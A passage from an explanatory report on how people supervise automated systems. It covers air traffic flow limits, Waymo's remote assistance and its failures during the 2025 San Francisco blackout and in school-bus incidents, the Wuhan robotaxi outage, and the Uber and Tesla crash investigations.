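A traffic manager can reject a route that looks wrong, but could hardly check a recommendation based on more than 200 sources of data and every flight in the country. Bainbridge called this task impossible. A stronger protection is that a controller, not the traffic manager, keeps the aircraft apart. If SMART sends too many flights towards one sector, the result should be delay and a busy controller, who can refuse more traffic, rather than a collision. A plan that overloaded several sectors at once would be more dangerous.

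### Limiting traffic to protect the controller

Air traffic control keeps supervision workable partly by limiting the traffic each controller has to supervise. Flow managers compare the number of flights due to enter each sector with the number its controller can handle, and delay some if there are too many, preferably before take-off. When the UK's flight-planning software failed in August 2023, NATS restricted traffic in this way so that staff could process flight plans by hand.

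The fan-out formula shows how such a limit works. Suppose an aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross a sector and needs 36 seconds of the controller's time. Twenty aircraft would take up all of the controller's time, and 14 would take up 70%, the level above which performance tends to fall. If thunderstorms raise the work to 54 seconds per aircraft, 14 aircraft need more time than the controller has, and the limit has to drop to nine to stay within 70%.

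The shift supervisor can also split the sector. Each half then takes six minutes to cross, but handing aircraft between the halves creates new work. If that adds 10 seconds on each side, each controller can take six aircraft, so two controllers handle 12 in total, not 18. Each further split therefore gains less, which is one reason flow managers also need the power to delay flights. Too little traffic is also a problem. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) treats a controller's load as a range from too low to too high and examines vigilance along with workload.

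Automation creates pressure to raise these limits. If software separated the aircraft and the controller needed only 12 seconds to check each one, the same 70% would allow 42 aircraft. If the software then failed, separating them by hand would take more than twice the time available. A safe limit has to be based on the number of aircraft the controller could take over, unless a backup system can keep them apart while traffic is reduced.

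#### Whether roads have an equivalent

Roads do have flow control. Traffic lights on motorway slip roads let cars join a few at a time, and some cities hold traffic at signals on the edge of a congested centre. But engineers set these limits to keep traffic moving, without considering how many vehicles a remote assistant or a traffic centre can handle. Most drivers also don't file plans that would let a city predict demand street by street.

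A robotaxi company is in a better position because it knows where its cars are, assigns their trips, and can hold idle cars in a depot, much as aircraft are held at the gate. It could therefore limit the number of cars in any district where one power failure would affect every junction. The earlier staffing example had 800 cars in the area and 34 assistants free to deal with a blackout, each able to serve 11 cars. The limit there would be 374 cars, or about 260 to keep the assistants no more than 70% busy.

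The limit has to be in place before the power fails. Flow managers can delay aircraft that haven't taken off, but those already in the sector still need a controller. Similarly, robotaxis already among junctions without working signals would still need answers. The company would therefore have to turn away passengers on ordinary days to prepare for a rare power failure, and a competitor without a limit would carry them. Flow control works in aviation because it binds every airline. A comparable rule for roads would need an authority that could set one limit for all the fleets in a district and lower it when a storm is coming.

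## Robotaxi fleets in service and when they stop together

The American rules described earlier don't limit how many robotaxis a remote centre may support, so each company chooses its own number. Waymo has published the most about its choice. In February 2026, it reported the figures used in the earlier staffing example, about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles. It also reported that each week the fleet drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. The median one-way delay between a car and an assistant was about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

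These figures set an upper limit on how much help people can be giving. Seventy people on duty at all times supply 705,600 minutes of work a week. Even if they were all constantly busy, each ride would get less than two minutes of help, or about 11 seconds per mile driven. If Waymo's numbers are right, its assistants can't be driving the cars remotely.

### The car decides when a person looks

Waymo's assistants help vehicles on request and don't continuously monitor any of them. According to the company's letter to Senator Markey, the driving software sends a request, and a dispatch system passes it to a free assistant. The assistant may check whether a passenger has left something dirty in the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software accepts or rejects the advice, and the assistant then waits for a request from another car.

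The driving software determines when a person supervises it, by requesting help. Waymo says the software sometimes does this as an extra safeguard even when it could confidently proceed. But as with any management by exception, a mistake the software doesn't detect produces no request. Supervision then depends on passengers, other drivers or the police noticing the mistake and pressing a help button or phoning the company.

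Waymo also told Markey that the software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an assistant answers. For example, a car can continue without advice if the delivery van blocking its lane drives off. Such requests take up little staff time, which helps explain how 70 people can serve 3,000 cars. They also provide little supervision, because the car acts before anyone has checked its decision. The requests that caused trouble in the December 2025 blackout, by contrast, left cars standing at dark junctions until somebody answered.

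The pool is also less flexible than in the earlier staffing model, where any assistant could answer any car. Waymo's assistants need a separate certificate for each type of request, and only a senior team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 people can answer some kinds of request. Waymo measures its assistants by correctness and handling time, and stops them working after a mistake until they have retrained. According to the company, an outside auditor spent several days in 2025 observing training and daily operations at one of its centres, and confirmed that it follows the industry's guidance on remote assistance. Those observations would not show how the centre copes with a surge.

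### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey sent the same questions to seven companies in February 2026. The table combines their written replies with the delays listed in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his staff's report on the answers.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
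| Motional | Approve or suggest paths | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise; a reserve tool can move a car at 2 mph | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | Advise or suggest paths | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that reported letting remote staff take over the driving. They may do so as a last resort, when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Waymo's reserve tool is only for moving a stopped car from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder, and as of February nobody had used it outside training.

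Remote driving could help clear a blocked street, though each person can drive only one car at a time. Delay matters more in remote driving than in remote assistance. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla gave Markey no figure for its delay.

Markey's office treats the wide range of delays as evidence of risk, but the 300-millisecond figure it cites comes from research on remote driving. For remote assistance, the wait for an available worker is likely to matter much more. Waymo said the average time from request to advice was "a matter of seconds", but that average could still include waits of many minutes on a few bad evenings.

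Zoox's letter describes the clearest plan for overload. The company monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. This resembles flow control in aviation, except that Zoox itself decides when to apply it. Zoox didn't tell Markey what workload triggers a reduction.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Aurora's Interiano wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that the companies' numbers aren't comparable, and Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material because software resolves so many of them without a person. The companies could meet those objections by using common definitions to publish how many requests their cars send and how many a person answers. Motional did report that unusual static obstacles had fallen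 from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but this is a share of the total, so it doesn't show whether the cars now need less help overall.

Markey's office suspects that the companies are hiding how much their cars depend on people. The refusals alone don't prove this, and Waymo's ceiling of less than two minutes a ride is evidence against the strongest version of the suspicion.

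### Growth since February

By September 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 vehicles and served 14 American cities, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). That month it completed about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone, according to regulators' data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). That is almost as many as it had reported for all its cities in February. Unnamed people told the news site Semafor that Waymo aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, as Stumpf reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026).

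None of these reports gives a newer figure for the number of assistants. If there were still 70, each would now have about 57 vehicles instead of 43. Keeping February's ratio would take about 93 assistants for 4,000 vehicles and 467 for 20,000. Waymo expects to need proportionally fewer because its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves, which is a good argument for ordinary days but not for a blackout.

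### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The times below come from Waymo's filing with its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, and from company and city statements reported by The Voice of San Francisco.

| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| From noon | Waymo's count of cars entering the outage area begins. Early on, most cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and continue. |
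| Afternoon | More cars request confirmation at dark junctions. The city's emergency department receives reports of stalled cars. |
| Towards evening | Requests arrive faster than assistants answer them, and cars stand at junctions waiting. |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up parking its cars or recalling them to depots. |
| 11 pm | The count ends at just over 800 cars. |
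| 21 December | Service resumes, except in limited areas that still have no power. |

The city and the company disagree about when the trouble began. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, said that problems with driverless cars started almost immediately. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that the cars coped at first and that problems grew as the outage continued into the evening. Both could be right, since a company with hundreds of cars on the road might regard a few stalled ones as ordinary even when they are enough to trouble a dispatcher.

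Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help during the "peak outage period" defined in its filing. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Over the whole day, the fleet drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals.

Some reports count the 1,593 stops as separate cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled ones. Only about 800 cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. The number that stopped at least once could be anything up to about 800.

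The 7,000 crossings also give a rough idea of the load on the assistants. If all of them happened between noon and 5:55 pm, they averaged about 20 a minute. If each needed one minute of an assistant's time, they would have kept about 20 people busy. A pool the size of February's might have managed that on top of its other work. The backlog therefore suggests that requests came in bursts, took longer than a minute or had to be repeated, or that many of the people on duty could not answer this kind of request. The company's request logs would show which. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed an "operational management failure" in handling the surge, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

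#### The phone line failed too

City staff called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, including the call mentioned earlier that was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie reached Waymo's executives himself almost at once.

Thirty-one calls in an evening is not many, but Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the phone line, so some of the same staff probably handled both. As a result, the people who could see which junctions were blocked had no quick way to tell the company which cars to move first.

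SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and getting in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation. At a regulators' conference in January, a Waymo representative had described "a small number of instances" of obstruction, Axios reported.

#### Why Waymo didn't stop the service sooner

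Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the city hearing in March that the company tries to get passengers to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips or pause the service. Waymo also found that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity were too optimistic.

The controllers in Dekker and Woods's study faced the same difficulty. Stopping the service when the first junctions went dark would have stranded passengers over what might have been a short outage. By the time the outage was clearly going to last, the cars were already in the area, and many could not leave until their requests were answered. With a written threshold, such as a number of dark junctions or a waiting time for requests, managers would not have to make that judgement during the emergency.

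#### Who moved the cars

Carroll told the hearing that city responders had to move many of the stalled cars and were becoming "a default roadside assistance". But Waymo told KQED that it knew of 62 cars that had to be retrieved by hand, and that its own roadside staff or tow trucks had done this. It said first responders had moved a Waymo twice.

SFCTA is a city body, but its account is closer to Waymo's. It counts at least 63 retrievals and says first responders directly handled at least two. Waymo's filing is consistent with either total, because if more than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on, at most 63 did not.

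Carroll may have been referring partly to a longer-term trend. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) quotes her as saying that responders having to move the cars "has started to happen". Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief in the fire department, told the hearing that firefighters can ask Waymo to move a car but can't always get through, and that remote staff sometimes can't move it. An officer who spends half an hour on the phone or directing traffic around a stopped car loses that time even if a tow truck eventually takes the car away. The evidence supports two cases of responders moving cars that night and not many more, but a count of cars moved understates the city's work.

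#### Cars blocking cars

*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the commentary by legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith mentioned earlier, suggests that when robotaxis block other robotaxis, a system that treats each car as independent may have difficulty freeing them in the right order. An assistant viewing one car's cameras sees a stationary vehicle ahead but may not know that it is another Waymo waiting in the same queue for an answer.

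Smith also offered three explanations for the stoppage, which he labelled speculation. The outage might have cut the wireless link. The cars might have rejected every suggestion the assistants made. Or the company might have sorted and assigned requests poorly, which could cause much longer delays than a shortage of staff would. Three days after the blackout, Waymo confirmed that there had been a backlog, which makes a complete loss of the link unlikely but is consistent with the other two explanations.

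Smith also says that a car is arguably level 3 instead of level 4 if it simply pauses in a traffic lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not. This matters for supervision because a level 3 system depends on a person responding in time, whereas at level 4 a slow answer from a remote assistant should be no more than an inconvenience.

#### What Waymo has changed

Waymo has updated the software across its fleet so that cars receive information about regional power cuts and cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. It told the hearing that it had also revised its response to outages, improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and begun to triage operational problems.

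The software change should help most, but it removes a human check. The other changes are harder to judge. Cooper couldn't say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges, and Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Cooper also would not commit to linking Waymo's software directly to the city's notices to avoid an area, but California's rules on emergency geofencing now require companies to act on such messages.

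### The Wuhan outage

Many robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Zhang (2026) reports in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* that police began receiving calls about stationary cars at around 8:57 pm. A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 driverless vehicles in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*.

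Many of the cars stopped with hazard lights flashing on major roads and elevated highways. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars from behind. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a journey that normally takes about 20 minutes. He could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

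#### What caused it

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" in a preliminary finding, which is still the only official one. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped at once, the cause was more likely a breakdown in communication with the company's servers than a fault in the driving software. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought either a communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms could have triggered an automatic safe stop.

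Later Chinese coverage sounds more certain than the evidence allows. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a news site commentary published a hundred days after the event, says that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and stopped where they were, but names no source for this. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised in April to publish its findings. In September, 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on the service's return, noted that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed.

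#### What remote staff could do

If Zhu is right, remote staff lost both their view of the road and their means of sending advice. Passengers' experiences only partly fit this. One pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached an employee who blamed a network fault and told him he could get out. Another pressed it several times and was cut off each time, then phoned the company more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway after the emergency system finally responded, so the company may have kept control of some cars or regained contact with his.

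If Apollo Go kept to China's limit of three vehicles per remote safety officer, at least 34 officers were responsible for 100 stopped cars, more than 14 times as many people per car as Waymo has. The higher staffing made little difference to the passengers, because officers can't help a car they can't reach.

#### How the authorities responded

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended rides throughout Wuhan. Some early reports said service had already resumed, but later ones describe a suspension of about four months before service returned to three outer districts in August.

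The national authorities went further and stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, Alvarez (2026) reported at the end of April in *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan*. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities, according to Gioino, who cites Bloomberg. According to the July commentary, a draft mandatory national standard completed in June would require driverless cars to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance by themselves.

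The Chinese draft is meant to make cars less dependent on remote staff, while California's 30-second rule for calls from first responders is meant to make the staff easier to reach. San Francisco needed staff who were easier to reach, and would also have benefited from cars that depended on them less. In Wuhan, enough staff on the phones could have calmed passengers and told the police where the cars were, but they might not have been able to move any of the cars.

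### An overloaded pool and a failed common system

The two events looked alike from the street, but in San Francisco too few people were available to respond to the cars in time, while in Wuhan the cars appear to have lost a system they all relied on.

The companies' records would make it easy to tell an overloaded pool of assistants from the failure of a shared system. In an overload, every assistant is busy, the queue of requests keeps growing, and cars drive off one by one as answers arrive. When a shared system fails, many cars stop within a short time wherever they are, and the assistants may have blank screens and nothing to do. The gradual build-up in San Francisco, and the high share of cars that eventually drove on, fit an overload. The sudden stop in Wuhan fits a shared-system failure, although the investigation has not confirmed it.

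Extra assistants, fewer requests, better sorting of requests and limits on the number of cars in a district help with an overload, but they do little if the link or the central server is down. A company then needs cars that can leave the traffic lane without help, and separate systems for different parts of the fleet so that one fault can't stop them all. Waymo's centres can take over one another's work, which protects against the loss of one centre but not the loss of the mobile network in the city where the cars are. The company says its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over. In a crowded city, hundreds of cars might have to look for such a place at the same time.

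A large earthquake could cause both failures at once by knocking out traffic signals, blocking roads and damaging mobile networks. iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* quotes Koopman, who argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. A company could provide some of that proof by cutting the link to part of its fleet in a drill at a quiet hour and recording where each car stops.

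### What the crash figures can and can't answer

Waymo's main reply to its critics is that its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. It told Markey that over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It puts the reduction in San Francisco at 88%.

Waymo computed these figures itself. Its online safety hub compares the crash rates of its driverless cars with benchmarks for human drivers on surface streets, focusing on crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo (2025) stopped displaying results for all police-reported crashes, explaining that police data in California miss many crashes that only damage property. This is a fair reason, since the missing reports make human drivers look safer than they are, and the results can still be downloaded. The company files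 its crash reports with federal regulators without redacting the descriptions, so outsiders can check part of the calculation. The human benchmark is more open to error because it has to match the roads and conditions in which the robotaxis drive.

A reduction anywhere near 90% would be a strong argument for having these cars on the road, and it could easily outweigh an evening of blocked junctions. It would not show that supervision works, because the crash rate depends on the software, the sensors and the choice of roads as well as the assistants. The same rate could result whether the assistants prevented many crashes or the software was good enough that they prevented none. Every company told Markey that its software would refuse dangerous advice. An error involving a school bus in Austin has since put that claim in doubt, and an overall crash rate can't show how often such refusals succeed.

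Crash rates also leave out most of the harm that a stopped fleet causes. They exclude the disruption from a car that stands in a junction for 20 minutes without being hit, and the harm to a patient whose ambulance it delays. Mass stoppages are also too rare to affect an average over 127 million miles. At February's rate of about 190 miles per car per day, the 800 cars in the outage area would have driven about 150,000 miles on a full normal day, or about 0.1% of that total.

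Measuring supervision takes other numbers, such as the response and clearance times proposed earlier and how often an answer is wrong. California already collects one such figure, since Waymo counted its 1,593 stops by the state regulator's definition of a stoppage. But that total counts a two-minute blockage of a junction the same as an hour-long one.

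## Investigations of failures that a person was meant to catch

Accident investigators can often use video, software logs and interviews to reconstruct what a supervisor did on a particular day, which crash rates can't show. They have done this for people behind the wheel, a remote assistant answering one question, and control room staff responsible for a whole network. The further these people were from the machine, the more they depended on it to alert them to problems.

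### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, published its findings in 2019.

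| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classifies her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow | Looking ahead |
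| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Takes the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because false alarms were making the car brake hard for no reason. They relied on the operator to handle any real emergency during that second, but the car gave no alert until the delay ended. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In simulations Volvo ran for the investigation, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

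The operator had a clear view of the road and full control of the car. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and investigators found she had been streaming a television show on her phone. They gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also listed three contributing causes, all of which they traced to Uber's poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

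Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then removed the second person and gave the record-keeping to the driver. Uber regarded the second person's job as data collection, but that person would also have noticed a driver watching a phone. Managers could have reviewed video of the operators but rarely did. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators, began monitoring their attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

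The operator got an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be of any use. An alert at 5.6 seconds would have left about twice the average takeover time in the driving experiments.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the 2023 recall

Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, left supervision to its customers, whereas Uber's operator was an employee whom the company could train and watch. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles.

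NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, and found 467 in which Autopilot appeared to be relevant. In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. The records for 109 of the 211 were detailed enough to estimate how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19. Most of the drivers braked or steered in the last second or not at all.

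NHTSA blamed a mismatch between the very wide range of conditions in which drivers could use Autopilot and its weak checks on their attention. The regulator described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected the system to do and what it could do. The test-track drivers who sat and watched their Volvo approach a garbage bag had the same false expectation, and NHTSA's crash records suggest that it also occurs outside experiments.

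In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million vehicles, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made the attention warnings more prominent and suspended use of the system for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. When NHTSA closed its original investigation, it opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a remedy works. By then it knew of 20 crashes involving cars that had the update. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The query was still open late in 2025.

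In the crash records, many drivers using Autopilot had a clear view of the hazard for several seconds but did nothing. The regulator treated this as a defect in the car as well as a mistake by the driver. Trips on which the driver took over in time produced no crash report, so the records can't be used to measure how often that happened.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus showing its red lights on an undivided road. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a bus in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms (hinged signs on its side) extended. An empty Waymo robotaxi approached from the opposite direction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, uses video to reconstruct what happened next.

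The Waymo robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then overtook the bus in the next lane. The robotaxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

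In Austin, the car's software had made the right decision and the person it consulted reversed it, so the car would have done better with no answer. Staffing models don't account for this kind of failure, because they count a request as dealt with once somebody has answered it. During the San Francisco blackout, by contrast, cars waited too long for an answer.

#### What might explain the answer

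The NTSB has not published which images the assistant saw, how long the answer took or why it was wrong. A flashing lamp is dark for part of each cycle, so the assistant may have missed it in a short look or a still picture, although that would not hide the stop arms. The assistant may have inferred from the traffic streaming past that the bus was not loading, or may have rushed, since Waymo measures its staff by handling time as well as correctness.

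The wording of the question could also have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so "No" is the right answer if either condition is false. The reply would be the same whether the assistant misread one detail or both, so the software could not have used it to determine which was in dispute. With separate questions, an assistant who recognised the bus but missed the lights would have confirmed that it was a school bus, and the car could have waited for that reason alone.

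A wrong "no" is also much more serious than a wrong "yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing instead of making an empty car wait until the bus has left. A company could therefore let one person's answer keep a car stopped but require a second person, or matching sensor data, before the car passes a bus. Waymo says its software can reject an assistant's advice, but in Austin it did not, even though the car had stopped for the bus on its own.

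The assistant behind the Austin mistake was in a Michigan suburb, so the popular explanation that overseas staff are to blame does not apply. At a Senate hearing in February, Edward Markey attacked Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines. The Daily Dot's *“Fully autonomous” until it isn’t* quotes him calling overseas staff "a safety issue" and asking whether they have US driving licences. Bringing all the jobs to the US would not have prevented this mistake, though a single case can't show whether staff abroad make more mistakes or fewer.

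Eleven days later, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a pupil who had run out between cars near a school, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before the impact, and the pupil reported minor injuries. An assistant, also in Novi, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Nobody in Michigan could have intervened in the moment before the collision, so the assistant's job started after it. The preliminary findings describe no mistake in how the assistant did that job.

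#### The earlier software fault

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before the mistake in January, and the original fault involved no assistant. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a robotaxi that stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side, close to pupils getting off.

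Waymo found the cause in its own software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's filing for a recall of 3,067 vehicles, describes a feature that moved its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An update released in August changed how the software predicted what others on the road would do. After the update, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo corrected this across the fleet between 5 and 17 November with a new version that included other improvements for school buses.

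The car in Austin two months later did stop, and it waited for the assistant's reply. Based on the preliminary findings, this was a different failure with the same result. Other violations followed the update. By January there had been at least four since November, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the Austin school district's total at 24. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but Waymo refused.

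#### Whether the remedy worked

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

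Both statements can be true. If the incidents after the remedy were concentrated between November and March, a further improvement in the spring could have ended them. But the months without a citation include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires a record of the violation. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas Atlanta relied on people who happened to be watching.

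Koopman and Waymo also disagree about how the cars compare with human drivers. Waymo told CBS News that its cars do better around school buses and pointed out that human drivers in Austin had committed over 10,000 such violations a year. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's rate was perhaps ten times worse than the human rate. Comparing total violations would be misleading because Austin has vastly more human drivers than robotaxis. A fair comparison would need the number of times each group met a stopped bus, which neither Waymo nor Koopman gives.

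For supervision, it would be more useful to know how many of the later violations followed an assistant's answer. If most did, the remedy is training, better images and better questions. If the software drove on without asking, as it did in the autumn of 2025, changing the assistants' work would not help. NHTSA's query is meant to identify the causes. The NTSB expected its inquiry to take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

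### Construction zones and floods

The Austin car at least sent a request. Waymo's other recalls of 2026 concern cars that met something dangerous and kept going.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of robotaxis entering closed parts of freeways. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. The other seven happened on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

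The flood case happened in San Antonio, according to The Next Web (2026). On 20 April an empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

Neither recall report mentions a request for help, though a car may still have sent one, since the forms cover the defect and its remedy, not remote staff. The cars that failed to recognise a construction zone would not be expected to ask for help, because their software had detected no problem. The flooded road is more troubling because the software had detected the danger and the car still drove on. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing warned that such systems might do this.

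The remedies in the NHTSA report include changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" in construction zones, which suggests that remote staff could do little once a car was inside one. Passengers could sometimes tell that something was wrong. One told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge".

The people who intervened were managers. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met on 20 April to review the Phoenix cases and restricted freeway driving until the company had better information about planned closures. It imposed restrictions again on 19 May, the day after the cars drove between the cones. Waymo also excluded some roads when the flood risk was high. A committee's job is far easier than that of an assistant with one video and a waiting car, because the committee can take hours or days, consult the records and stop every car at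 once. But it acts after the event. Its first meeting came nine days after the first Phoenix case and one day after five more.

Freeway service resumed in late June with new software, and the problem came back. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California banned the cars from its freeways in November after further incidents, including one in which a robotaxi tried to pass a police car that was weaving across the lanes to hold traffic back. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and issued another recall, which also covers junctions where an officer or city worker directs traffic by hand. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, an officer has only hand signals to control traffic, and so cannot control a car that misreads them.

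### The alarm failure behind the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A joint US-Canadian task force published the official account in 2004. Both this case and the British one described below involved conventional automation rather than AI, but in each, people depended on software to show them the state of a network.

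The trouble started in northern Ohio, in the control room of a company called FirstEnergy.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 pm | A software fault stops the control room's alarms. No warning indicates that they have stopped. |
| 3:05 pm | A high-voltage line sags into a tree and disconnects. |
| 3:32 pm | A second line touches a tree and disconnects. |
| 3:41 pm | A third line disconnects. |
| About 3:42 pm | A FirstEnergy operator concludes that the computers are not working properly. |
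| 4:06 pm | The loss of another major line starts a cascade that nobody can stop by hand. |

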